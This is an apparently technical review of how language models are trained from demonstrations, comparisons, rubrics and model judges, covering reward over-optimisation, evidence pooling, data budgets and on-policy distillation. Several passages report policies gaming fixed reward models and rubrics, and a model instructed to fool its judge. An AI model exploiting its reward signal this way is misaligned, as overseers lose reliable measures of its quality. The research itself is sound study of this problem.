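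Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it for language models in 2022 by optimising against a fixed reward model. The reward model's scores kept rising, while a separate measure of true quality rose and then fell. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, reproduced the pattern with small computer programs, whose true quality they could measure by running them. Selecting programs by running them raised the average result from 0.08 with one sample to 0.83 with 2,048. With a simple learned scorer, the average peaked at about 512 samples and fell back to 0.10 by 2,048. In a larger set of programs, quality levelled off instead of falling.

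The same thing happened in reinforcement learning. When Reddy M and Karmakar trained a policy against a frozen reward model, the policy's score from that model rose while the true result fell by 90%. They then refitted the reward model during training, using real execution results for a tenth of the data. The final result was six times as good as with the frozen model, and better than when a language model supplied the same number of new labels.

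The researchers also asked whether only errors designed to persuade would mislead the judge. When they instructed a language model to fool the judge, the judge's scores did not rise. But they found programs that the judge overrated by 0.53 just by searching through honest attempts. This suggests that over-optimisation would remain a problem even if no model learned to manipulate its judges.

A judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will select outputs. The best-of-n formula predicts that a judge whose scores correlate with quality at ρ will achieve a fraction ρ of the possible gain. In the larger set of programs, a scorer with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 0.32 of the gain from execution. On real coding problems, language model judges with a correlation of about 0.12 achieved 0.74, because they were good at picking out the best attempts even though their scores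 were otherwise unreliable. Selection depends on how well the judge ranks the top outputs, for which developers usually have the fewest labels.

Over-optimisation appeared in the fiction experiments too. Motwani and colleagues trained a model against a fixed rubric, a list of criteria for a good story. Its rubric score rose almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. When they trained models on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, the stories kept improving on that criterion for all 200 training steps, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

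### Helping the judge

One remedy is to ask the judge easier questions. Motwani and colleagues had their judge compare stories on one criterion at a time, and introduced a new criterion every 100 steps, before the policy could over-optimise the previous one. They always gave the newest criterion half the weight. They tested the two parts of the method separately, on fiction and on health conversations whose criteria several medical professionals had approved.

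| Reward | Fiction: win rate against the original | Health: improvement in score |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, all criteria at once | 57.5% | 7.5% |
| Comparisons, all criteria at once | 69.6% | not reported |
| Scores, criteria added gradually | 55.7% | 23.9% |
| Comparisons, criteria added gradually | 73.9% | 25.4% |

In fiction, nearly all the benefit came from replacing scores with comparisons, while on the health conversations it came mostly from adding the criteria gradually. Motwani and colleagues attribute the difference to the criteria. A judge can directly score whether a response lists the side effects of a treatment, because that question has a definite answer. Whether a plot is clear is less definite, so it is easier to say which of two plots is clearer.

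If 13 criteria count equally and the comparison is close, an overall verdict contains 1/169 (1/13²) as much information about one of them, such as originality, as a verdict on that criterion alone. This ratio overstates the case for separate verdicts, because judging every criterion separately requires 13 times as many questions. Under the same assumptions, 13 separate verdicts, one for each criterion, contain exactly as much information about the average difference across all criteria as 13 overall verdicts do. Separate verdicts help if the developer needs to know which part of a story is better, or if judges make fewer mistakes on narrow questions.

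If a judge overrates every program by the same amount, subtracting that amount makes its scores more accurate but leaves the same program on top. Reddy M and Karmakar prove that adjusting the average in this way cannot improve selection. To improve selection, a correction has to depend on the features that mislead the judge. Putting examples of real outcomes in a language model judge's prompt made its scores less accurate, whereas a separate model trained on such outcomes cut the error by 59%.

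A developer can also train the policy to make its work easier to check. Reddy M and Karmakar cite a 2024 study by Kirchner and colleagues, in which models trained to convince a weaker checker produced reasoning that people also found easier to verify. Only this result concerns human judges. In the experiments with rubrics and real outcomes, the judges were language models, and people may benefit more or less from the same help.

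### When checking costs as much as doing

Comparing two outputs can be easy even when it is hard to verify that either is the best possible. A person can't quickly prove that a route through 50 cities is the shortest, but can add up the lengths of two routes and pick the shorter one. Such comparisons could train a policy to find much better routes than the judge could plan, even if the judge doesn't know how far those routes are from the best.

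For professional work, the time saved by judging instead of writing depends on what the judge has to check. Suppose an expert needs seven hours to write a report, the average for a *GDPval* task, and one hour to compare two. The expert can make seven comparisons in the time it takes to write one demonstration. But if a proper comparison means redoing the analysis, it takes at least as long as a demonstration, and the expert has already done most of the work of writing one. Hong and colleagues note that their tasks take more work to evaluate than most standard benchmarks.

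Comparisons are most likely to identify responses better than the annotator could write when the quality is visible in the response itself. A reader can judge a whole summary or short story by reading it, and a physician can check whether an answer to a patient mentions the warning signs. The same is true of code if good tests exist. Comparisons are less likely to help in this way when the response is too short to need planning, or when its quality depends on a fact that the annotator does not know and cannot easily look up. In the second case, annotators may prefer the more confident answer, and collecting more comparisons from them would only reinforce the mistake.

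Omissions are even harder to catch by comparing outputs. If two literature reviews both miss the most important study, comparing them gives no evidence that the study exists, however carefully the judge reads. A judge who already knows the study could mark both reviews down, but a label that records only which review is better can't show this. An expert who writes their own review can include the study.

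## How much each source adds when the other is plentiful

A developer usually has to decide how to spend the next part of the budget, given the data already collected, rather than whether to collect any demonstrations at all. The value of another demonstration or comparison depends on what the existing data leave uncertain about the reward and on how training combines the two sources.

### Adding rewards or pooling evidence

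Li and colleagues analyze how demonstrations and comparisons combine for a single prompt with a fixed list of responses. In the standard pipeline, SFT learns to produce each response as often as it appears in the demonstrations. This is equivalent to fitting a reward to the demonstrations, because a Boltzmann-rational writer with the right reward would produce the same frequencies. Reinforcement learning then multiplies those frequencies by exp(r/β), where r is the reward estimated from the comparisons. The final policy is the same as one produced by the sum of the two rewards, each estimated separately.

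Joint training, which Li and colleagues call AIHF, fits one reward to all the data. If every observation counts equally, its estimate of the probability of response i is

πᵢ = (demonstrations of i + comparisons that i won) / (number of demonstrations + Σ nᵢⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ))

where nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between i and j, and the sum runs over every other response j. With only two responses, πᵢ + πⱼ is one, so the denominator is simply the number of observations.

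Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, one short and one long. People write the short one in 6 of 10 demonstrations and prefer it in 32 of 40 comparisons.

| Method (β = 1) | Calculation | Probability of the short response |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 6/10 | 0.60 |
| Comparisons only | 32/40 | 0.80 |
| Evidence pooled | 38/50 | 0.76 |
| Rewards added | odds of 1.5 × 4 = 6 | 0.86 |

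Pooling gives a weighted average of the two sources. Adding the rewards gives a higher probability than either source supports alone, because it treats them as evidence about different things. If writers and judges choose by the same reward, adding counts the shared information twice. With unlimited data and a true probability of 0.75, each source alone would give odds of 3 to 1, and the standard pipeline would multiply them to get 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.90.

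This doubling has the same effect as halving β, so a developer who tunes β can undo it when both sources are large and agree. The pipeline is more harmful when one source is small. In an example from Li and colleagues, two responses are equally good, 100 demonstrations split evenly, and 10 comparisons split 6 to 4 by chance. Pooling the data gives the favored response a probability of 0.51. Adding the rewards gives it 0.60, the same as the 10 comparisons alone.

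Adding the rewards can even reverse the ranking. If 1,000 demonstrations split 600 to 400 between two responses and 10 comparisons split 3 to 7, pooling the data gives the response more common in the demonstrations a probability of 0.60, while adding the rewards gives it 0.39. When its true probability is 0.6, ten comparisons favour it three times or fewer about 5% of the time.

Pooling demonstrations and comparisons assumes that writers and judges follow the same reward equally closely. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, cite research suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. Suppose a gentle merge wins 30 of 40 comparisons but appears in only 300 of 1,000 demonstrations. Pooling gives it a probability of 0.32, so the comparisons, which show what people want from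 the car, have almost no effect. Adding the rewards fitted to each source gives 0.56, which is closer to the 0.75 in the comparisons.

Giving the demonstrations less weight reduces this problem. If each one counted as a hundredth of a comparison, the pooled estimate would be 0.66. But to choose the weight well, the developer has to know how much to trust the writers.

When the assumptions of pooling hold and there are only two responses, the two sources are perfect substitutes. If one response is chosen with probability 0.76, 40 comparisons estimate that probability with a standard error of 0.068, and 10 more observations of either kind lower it to 0.060. After 4,000 comparisons, another 10 observations would lower the standard error by only about 0.1%. A demonstration would add more than that only if it showed something the comparisons had not covered.

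### What more comparisons added in practice

Li and colleagues illustrate the coverage case with a simulation of 50 responses in which the demonstrations leave out the last few. The standard pipeline gives those responses zero probability because SFT never produces them, and joint training restores them. But the simulation uses 200 comparisons for every pair, or 245,000 in total, and only 2,000 demonstrations. The comparisons alone would have been enough to rank all 50 responses, so the result shows the harm of multiplying by the SFT policy more clearly than any benefit from the demonstrations.

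Their experiments with language models vary the amount of data. In one, they trained a billion-parameter Pythia model with 10,000 demonstrations and either 5,000 or 10,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. A separate reward model scored the results.

| Method | 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Standard pipeline | 0.71 | 0.90 |
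| Joint training | 1.17 | 1.19 |

The second 5,000 comparisons raised the standard pipeline's score by 0.19 and joint training's by only 0.02. We would expect this if the reward model had already learned from the demonstrations most of what the extra comparisons could add. The evidence is weak, because the results come from three trials and most of the scores have uncertainties of around 0.1. Joint training's lead over the pipeline is clearer, and Li and colleagues report that it persisted at the other ratios they tried.

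The two sources were also more alike than usual because Li and colleagues took their demonstrations from the comparison dataset, keeping 10,000 preferred responses and discarding the rejected ones. Each demonstration had therefore already been chosen over another response, so it is not surprising that the demonstrations could substitute for comparisons.

A second experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 208,000 demonstrations and 61,000 comparisons from different datasets. Joint training raised the average on six benchmarks from 59.5 to 64.8, compared with 63.2 for DPO. A simplified version, which adds an SFT term to the DPO loss, did better as the weight on the demonstrations fell, averaging 63.5 at a weight of 0.01, 63.8 at 0.001 and 64.3 at 0.0001. Even at the lowest weight, the demonstrations may count for more than the weight suggests, because the log-probability of a long response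 is much larger in magnitude than the DPO loss.

### Demonstrations first, then questions

If the data are already fixed, a learner that multiplies the likelihoods reaches the same conclusion whether it processes the demonstrations or the comparisons first. Order matters when the developer can choose which comparisons to ask for, because demonstrations collected earlier can guide that choice.

Bıyık and colleagues studied this for robots, building on a method called DemPref that Palan and colleagues had presented in 2019. The robot starts with a broad range of possible rewards, narrows it with a few demonstrations, and then asks people to compare trajectories. It picks each question by the information it expects to gain about the reward:

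information gained = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's own uncertainty about the answer

Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A comparison can never provide more than one bit. In the four-response example, suppose the developer thinks D's reward is equally likely to be 1 above C's or 1 below it. A comparison would provide a full bit if the judge always picked the better response, but the judge does so only 73% of the time, so it provides about 0.16 bits. Once D has three more wins than C, the developer can be 95% sure that D is better, and the next comparison provides only 0.03 bits.

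If the possible gap were 3 instead of 1, the first comparison would provide 0.72 bits, because judges would rarely make a mistake. The best questions are therefore easy for the judge to answer but impossible for the developer to predict. Bıyık and colleagues criticise an earlier selection rule that didn't account for the judge's uncertainty. That rule could select a question about whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour, and it would have given two identical options a perfect score.

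Bıyık and colleagues state in their Theorem 2 that collecting demonstrations before choosing questions yields at least as much information as the reverse order. If the questions are held fixed and don't affect the demonstration, it adds the same information whenever it arrives. A question chosen with the demonstration in hand is also at least as useful as one chosen without it. This argument is sound for a single question, but the proof needs more for a series, because the robot picks the best next question each time and a greedy series can fall short of the best series. They note elsewhere in the paper that their greedy method has no general guarantee.

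The theorem applies only to demonstrations that the robot collects passively. Developers who ask for demonstrations on particular prompts are asking questions too, and may need comparisons or test results to find the prompts where demonstrations would help. Qu and colleagues similarly began the experiments with human openings by identifying the problems that the model kept failing.

For language models, there is a stronger reason to start with demonstrations. The policy almost never samples responses like C until SFT has made them more likely.

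The same framework gives a stopping rule. The robot should stop asking questions when the best one available is worth less than it costs. If a question had to provide at least 0.05 bits to be worth asking, the developer in the example would ask for the first comparison between C and D but not for another after reaching 95% confidence. A developer could use the same calculation to choose between a comparison and a demonstration, by estimating how much information about the reward each provides per dollar.

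It is difficult to estimate how much a demonstration adds. Bıyık (2022) points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that a demonstration reveals what the person did at every step, while a comparison reveals one choice. A written response of 100 tokens reveals 100 choices, but many of them are about wording that doesn't affect quality. DemPref assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which makes the calculation manageable for a robot arm but is unrealistic for text.

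### When demonstrations make comparisons unnecessary

Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove how quickly demonstrations can reduce the work left for comparisons. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, first imitates the demonstrations. It then uses comparisons to search only within a region around the imitating policy that should contain the expert's policy. The region's radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations.

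The theorem concerns regret, the total reward that the learner loses, compared with always using the best policy, over T rounds of comparisons. Up to constants and some logarithmic factors, the regret is at most

√T × √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(n γ)

Here γ is the smallest nonzero probability with which the expert visits any state-action pair. For 1,000 rounds, the first term is 68 with 10 demonstrations, 26 with 1,000 and 3 with 100,000. Both terms approach zero as the number of demonstrations, n, grows, so comparisons eventually add almost nothing.

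This follows from Macuglia and colleagues' assumption that the demonstrations come from the optimal policy, which is the policy the comparisons are meant to find. Anyone who only wants to reproduce the best possible behaviour does not need comparisons once they have enough demonstrations of it. The theorem's contribution is the rate at which comparisons become redundant as demonstrations are added.

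People in the four-response example break the assumption. As demonstrations accumulate, the boundary tightens around a policy that writes B 25% of the time and C 75%. BRIDGE soon excludes the policy that always writes D, because the two have no response in common. After that, no number of comparisons can raise the reward much above the writers' average of 1.75, which is 1.25 below D's.

The term with γ also limits what the result implies for text. If every sequence of tokens counts as a separate state, even an excellent writer reaches most of them with very low probability. The bound would then require impossibly many demonstrations unless the theory treated similar texts alike.

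In an experiment on a small grid, 80 perfect demonstrations left 29% of the candidate policies inside the boundary, and 1,000 left 8%. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the actions with random ones to simulate mistakes, about 66% remained with either number of demonstrations. With a fifth replaced, more than 90% remained. Noisy demonstrations therefore leave many more policies for comparisons to rule out, and collecting more equally noisy demonstrations hardly reduces that number.

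BRIDGE also had lower regret than either imitation or comparisons alone in four control tasks, with 2 to 30 demonstrations. All of these demonstrators were optimal or trained on the true reward, so the experiments test the favourable case.

### Exchanging one kind of feedback for another

The most direct way to measure how well demonstrations and comparisons substitute for each other is to replace some of one with the other. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) does this in four simulated control tasks. Its method, LEOPARD, trains one reward model to rank good demonstrations above the agent's own behaviour and to agree with pairwise comparisons. It can also learn from rankings of demonstrations and from examples of bad behaviour.

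For each task, the researchers chose an amount of comparisons or good demonstrations that allowed moderate but not excellent performance. When they combined the two, they used half of each amount. The table gives the average final reward over 16 runs, where higher is better.

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
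| Good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

Replacing half of the comparisons with demonstrations greatly improved the result in Cliff Walking and probably helped in Ant. Replacing half of the demonstrations with comparisons made no clear difference in three tasks and seems to have hurt in Lunar Lander. In Half Cheetah, the mixture's lead is about the size of the standard errors. Brown and colleagues conclude that no combination is best everywhere, though combining comparisons with good demonstrations consistently worked well.

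In Cliff Walking, agents trained only on comparisons apparently learned to avoid the cliff but not to reach the goal, which the demonstrations showed directly. The agent loses 1 point per step, loses 100 for falling off the cliff and gains 5 for each step at the goal. An episode has 250 steps, so an agent that never falls and never reaches the goal scores −250, and the agents trained only on comparisons averaged almost exactly this score. The published averages omit runs in which the agent fell unusually often. These included three of the 16 runs with good demonstrations and none of the runs with comparisons only, so the gap between the two groups may be smaller than it looks.

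LEOPARD also did much better than a staged method that fitted its reward model to demonstrations first and then to comparisons. In Ant, the best staged version scored −766, while LEOPARD scored 2,630 with the same feedback. Some of the gap may be because the two methods use different losses for demonstrations. The result is consistent with the theorem about order, because DemPref carries everything it learned from the demonstrations into the later questions, whereas a neural network can lose what it learned from one dataset while training on the next. A developer can collect demonstrations first and still train the reward model on both sources together.

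### Dividing a fixed budget

LEOPARD's agents knew nothing about their tasks at the start, but a pretrained language model can already produce many good responses, so it may need fewer demonstrations. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, tested this with more than 1,000 training runs on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They split totals of 100 to 20,000 examples between SFT and preference training, usually DPO, with 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% going to SFT. The tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics.

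| Budget or task | What worked best |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 examples | SFT on demonstrations alone |
| Larger budgets, most tasks | some SFT, with a growing share of comparisons, often three quarters |
| Mathematics with 10,000 examples | even 10% for SFT was far better than none |

In mathematics, even the best split between demonstrations and comparisons gave only a modest improvement over SFT alone. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, a budget of 5,000 examples (1,250 demonstrations for SFT and 3,750 comparisons) matched one of 20,000 (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons). At that point, another demonstration added almost nothing, and a very large number of them may even have cancelled the benefit of the extra comparisons.

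With a total of 10,000 mathematics examples, using a tenth or less for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations improved results on benchmarks such as GSM8K by 15 to 20% compared with preference training alone. Raghavendra and colleagues examined 50 answers by hand to find out why. The original model often gave an answer without any working, even when told to reason step by step. Preference training alone made it show some steps, but it did not reliably learn the required format. A small amount of SFT fixed the formatting problem.

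The comparisons contained worked solutions in the right format, but DPO could not make full use of them, probably because they were so unlike what the starting policy wrote. A weaker penalty for moving away from that policy helped slightly, which supports this explanation. On instruction following, where the format differed less from the model's usual style, the benefit of SFT grew more gradually.

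Measuring a budget by the number of examples assumes that a demonstration costs as much as a comparison. Raghavendra and colleagues paid about $0.0023 for each mathematics demonstration from GPT-4o and $0.0011 for each comparison. For human work, they cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. They recalculated the results with demonstrations costing from a fifth as much as a comparison to ten times as much. SFT alone remained the better choice only for small budgets or when demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons. These prices are for short tasks, and a report that takes an expert seven hours to write would cost far more.

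### A better reward or a better starting policy

Demonstrations may improve the final policy by improving the reward model, or only by giving reinforcement learning a better starting point. The difference matters when deciding what data to buy next, because a few hundred demonstrations may be enough for a better start, but more could stay useful throughout training if they also correct the reward.

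| Study | Do demonstrations shape the policy directly? | Do demonstrations train the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues | yes, through SFT | no |
| Macuglia and colleagues | yes, by limiting the search | no |
| LEOPARD | no | yes |
| Li and colleagues, Pythia models | yes, for both methods | only in joint training |
| Li and colleagues, simulated robots | only in the standard pipeline | only in joint training |

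The fixed-budget study measures how much a better starting policy helps preference training, because its demonstrations changed only the policy DPO started from and never entered DPO's loss. Its finding that demonstrations soon stop helping therefore applies to SFT. The study does not show whether the same demonstrations would have improved a reward model. BRIDGE also learns its reward from comparisons alone and uses demonstrations only to guide its search.

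LEOPARD never trains the agent to imitate, so its gains from demonstrations must come through the reward. In Cliff Walking, a reward that ranked the demonstrations highly was enough to lead the agent to the goal. This may be harder with text, because reinforcement learning has to sample a good response before it can reward one.

Li and colleagues come closer to separating the two effects. Their Pythia models started from the same fine-tuned policy under both methods, so a better start can't explain joint training's lead. The robot experiments are stronger evidence, because joint training finished ahead even though it started from a random policy and the standard pipeline started from one that had imitated the demonstrations. In Hopper, one of the three robot tasks, the demonstrations averaged a score of 3,560 and the preferred behaviour in the comparisons averaged 3,025. A reward model trained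 only on those comparisons had few examples of behaviour as good as the demonstrations and may have scored such behaviour inaccurately.

But joint training also keeps updating the reward model as the policy improves, while the standard pipeline trains it only once. Some of the gain could come from those updates, as it did for discriminators that researchers refitted during training.

RewardBench avoids this problem by directly testing whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. Joint training raised average accuracy on it from 71.2% to 72.6%. The improvement came almost entirely from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. Accuracy fell slightly in the two chat categories and hardly changed in safety. The reward model therefore learned something from the demonstrations that it had not learned from 61,000 comparisons, but only for some kinds of prompt.

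To separate the effects fully, an experiment would use demonstrations for SFT only, for the reward model only, for both and for neither, and repeat each version with different numbers of comparisons. The Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues came closest, and most of the benefit of demonstrations in them came through the policy. For a language model, the developer would also need test pairs that compare responses like C with the policy's usual samples, because a reward model can score well on ordinary pairs and still misjudge the rare responses that demonstrations are supposed to supply.

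## When models write the demonstrations and judge the comparisons

In the four-response example, people write the demonstrations and judge the comparisons. But in most of the training data that developers described in 2025 and 2026, models do the writing and much of the judging. A "demonstration" may be a sample from the policy that a judge chose, and a "comparison" may involve no judgement. A dataset's name therefore doesn't reliably show what the data can reveal about the reward.

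### Where the data come from

*Olmo 3* gives an unusually complete account. The SFT data for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model contain 2.27 million examples.

| Kind of prompt | Share of examples | Main writer of the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | 42% | QwQ-32B |
| Programming | 30% | QwQ-32B |
| Chat and instruction following | 20% | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 |
| Languages other than English | 4% | DeepSeek-R1 |
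| Safety | 4% | DeepSeek-R1 |

People wrote some of the prompts, including those from logs of real conversations, but models wrote nearly all the responses. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote roughly three quarters of them. For one large set of Python problems, it answered each prompt up to 16 times, and the developers kept the answers that passed tests GPT-4.1 had written.

The comparisons for the non-reasoning version of the model are similar. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* breaks them down into 125,000 pairs in which a large model's answer automatically counts as better than a small model's, 125,000 in which GPT-4.1 chose between answers from a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 longer conversations.

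NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists 3.7 million mathematics examples written by two DeepSeek models and 3.5 million programming examples written by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. For chat, the model GLM-5 wrote several candidate responses to each prompt and a reward model chose one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its developers went further and stopped training a separate reward model for tasks that a program can't check. Instead, they collect rubrics and the policy itself judges responses against them, with what they call a minimal set of human annotations.

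All of these developers release their models' weights. Closed laboratories may differ, and Lambert notes that nobody outside them knows how they balance human and AI preferences. He adds that human data other than preferences is now used mainly for prompts and for tasks at the limit of what models can do.

### Demonstrations that are really comparisons

Suppose a developer samples 16 responses from the policy, has a judge pick the best, and fine-tunes the policy on the winner. The resulting dataset looks like any other set of demonstrations, but it adds only the judge's choice. That choice is equivalent to 15 comparisons with the same winner and carries at most four bits of information.

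Selecting the best of n samples adds almost no coverage. A response can be selected only if it is among the n samples, so selection makes it at most n times as likely as before. In the four-response example, best-of-16 can raise the probability of C from one in a million to at most 16 in a million.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) has a formula that covers both kinds of dataset. Fine-tuning on filtered text maximises

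Σ μ(y) × R(y) × log π(y)

where μ(y) is the probability that the source writes response y, R(y) is its reward, and the sum runs over responses with positive reward. Ordinary SFT is the special case in which every reward is one and μ is fixed, for instance by what people write. In methods such as STaR and ReST, which train a model on its own successful answers, μ is the policy or something close to it. The formula separates the two things a dataset can contribute: μ determines which responses the policy can learn, and R determines which of them it learns to prefer.

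This kind of training is close to reinforcement learning. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), following earlier work by Qin and Springenberg, starts from a reward of one for correct answers and zero for the rest. The trained policy's average reward is then the average, over the source's samples, of R(y) × π(y)/μ(y). Because any positive number u is at least 1 + log u, that average is at least

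average of R(y) × [1 + log π(y) − log μ(y)]

Only log π(y) depends on the policy being trained, so maximising this lower bound is the same as SFT on the correct samples. The derivation assumes that the trained policy never writes anything the source could not write, which is another form of the coverage condition. The bound can also be very loose. If D is the only correct response and the source writes it 2% of the time, perfect SFT produces a policy that always writes D, but the bound guarantees a success rate of only about 10%.

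If the useful information lies in the selection, then training a policy on its own unselected samples should leave it unchanged on average, since each response appears in the data as often as the policy already writes it. *GraphForge* (2026) tested this with a model that produces work files. The model made up to four attempts at each of 462 tasks, and the researchers fine-tuned it either on a random attempt or on one that a judge had chosen with a rubric. On the professional tasks of *GDPval*, training on random attempts lowered the model's rating by about 9 Elo points, equivalent to a 49% win rate against the original. Training on the judge's choices raised it by 7 to 34 points, equivalent to a win rate of 51% to 55%. These effects are small, but coverage can't explain the difference because all the versions drew on the same pool of attempts. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World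 Outcomes* (2026) found the same pattern with records of real programming sessions, where random selection brought no improvement but selection by a learned critic did.

Using a stronger model to write responses changes μ. If that model writes C 10% of the time, C will appear in about 81% of batches of 16, and the policy can learn a response it would never have sampled. *RubricHub* (2026) combines the two contributions by having several models answer each prompt and keeping the response with the highest rubric score. The chat data for Nemotron 3 Ultra work in much the same way, with GLM-5 providing coverage and the reward model ranking the responses. Neither method can supply a response that none of its writing models produces.

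### Teachers that score the policy's own samples

Another way to use a stronger model is to let the policy write and have the stronger model score what it wrote. This is on-policy distillation. For each token in the policy's response, the training signal is

log (teacher's probability of the token) − log (policy's probability of the token)

so the policy writes a token more often if the teacher finds it more likely than the policy does. DeepSeek-V4 learned in this way from more than ten specialist teachers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gives the shares of prompts for the first stage of its distillation: 35% went to a teacher for tasks with tools and software, 25% to one for reasoning, 20% to one for chat and 15% to one for visual tools. A frozen copy of the policy handled the remaining 5%.

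The chat teacher learned mainly from a reward model trained on preferences, and the reasoning teacher from checked answers. Both started from a policy fine-tuned on other models' responses. The final policy learns from these teachers through a score for each token, so everything the earlier data revealed reaches it in that one form.

Scoring each token also eases the coverage problem. Suppose C depends on six unusual choices in a row, each of which the policy makes one time in ten. The whole response then has a probability of one in a million, so a judge of finished responses would almost never see it. But the first choice appears in a tenth of the samples, and a teacher that recognises it can reinforce it until it is common. The second choice then appears often enough to reinforce, and so on.

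This fails if a single token accounts for all the improbability, such as a name the policy has never learned. The policy won't sample the name, so the teacher never scores it. Comparing the two models' probabilities for every possible token solves the problem only if the training loss weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities, as SFT does. Suppose the teacher gives the name a probability of 75% and the policy one in a million. With the teacher's weighting, the update to the name's score is proportional to the difference between the two probabilities, or about 0.75. With the policy's weighting, the update is multiplied by the policy's probability, which makes it tens of thousands of times smaller.

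### Turning a demonstration into a teacher

The teacher doesn't have to be a stronger model. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use the policy itself as the teacher, with a demonstration added to its prompt. The teacher gets the question, an example response and an instruction to answer in its own way. The policy writes a response from the question alone, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's.

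They show that this is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the reward

r(y) = log π(y | question, demonstration) − log π(y | question)

A response scores well if the model is more likely to write it with the demonstration in its prompt than without it. One demonstration is therefore enough to score any number of on-policy samples, without anyone comparing them. The derivation assumes that the model with the demonstration in its prompt behaves like the best policy close to the current one.

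This reward does not necessarily treat D as a mistake, unlike methods that rank each demonstration above a sample. If the model can infer from C what its writer was trying to do, seeing C may raise the probability of D. If the model mostly copies C, seeing C will lower it. The experiments do not show which would happen, because they measure correct answers and none includes a response better than the demonstrator's.

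On a test of choosing the right software tool, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 42% of the time alone and 100% with the demonstration in its prompt. The model could have reached that score by copying, since the demonstration contains the right choice, although Shenfeld and colleagues read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found the reasoning valid in all of them. The results after training are better evidence. The researchers wrote questions about natural disasters of 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended.

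| Method | Fully correct answers | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Original model, given the right article | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation also avoided some of the damage that imitation can do. SFT on medical answers without written reasoning lowered a reasoning model's accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while self-distillation on the same data raised it to 43.7%. On the skill tasks, the gains persisted when the model was allowed 128 attempts, so it could solve more problems, not just the same ones more reliably.

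Shenfeld and colleagues report that weighting by the teacher's probabilities worked best in practice, although their derivation calls for using the policy's. The example of the unknown name suggests why, at least for new facts. Sampling from the policy also mattered, since SFT on the teacher's responses did less well. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) likewise found that training on the teacher's text worked substantially worse than correcting the policy's text.

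Self-distillation depends on how much the model can learn from an example in its prompt. On science questions, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, 4 points better with a 7-billion-parameter model, and 7 points better with a 14-billion-parameter model. It worked poorly for teaching a model to reason at length if the model did not already do so. It also took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT.

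The teacher's extra information can take other forms. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) examines a version in which a frozen copy of the original model reads the reference solution and evaluates the policy's attempt, without writing a solution itself. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) lists failed tests, feedback on a finished attempt and learned criteria as other information a teacher can use. With such a teacher, a written example and a criticism both enter training through the information the teacher receives.

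### What a rubric can contain

An expert who writes a rubric can name something that appears in no sample, such as the study that both literature reviews missed.

Naming a criterion may still not be enough to teach it, because a criterion that every attempt fails has no effect under GRPO. *Autodata* (2026) accounts for this when selecting legal questions. Models write each question and its rubric, a model judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the instructions warn against questions on which all attempts score about the same. This makes sense for efficiency, but it favours criteria that the policy already meets sometimes. To teach criteria the policy never meets, a developer needs a response that satisfies them, or a teacher that can read the rubric while it scores the policy's tokens.

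Rubrics written by models have a further limit, because they can include only what the writing model knows to ask for.

### Agreement between models that share mistakes

Multiplying the likelihoods of demonstrations and comparisons assumes that, given the reward, errors in one are independent of errors in the other. This is doubtful when the same model supplies both. Suppose a misconception leads a model to write wrong answers to 10% of questions and, as a judge, to prefer those same wrong answers. On those questions, the comparisons agree perfectly with the demonstrations only because they repeat the same mistake.

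Developers have a practical reason to accept this risk. The Nemotron 3 Ultra team found that larger policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when the reward model was smaller, so they built a new judge from the SFT version of the policy. A judge as capable as the policy should catch more errors, but it will probably miss those that both models inherited from the SFT version.

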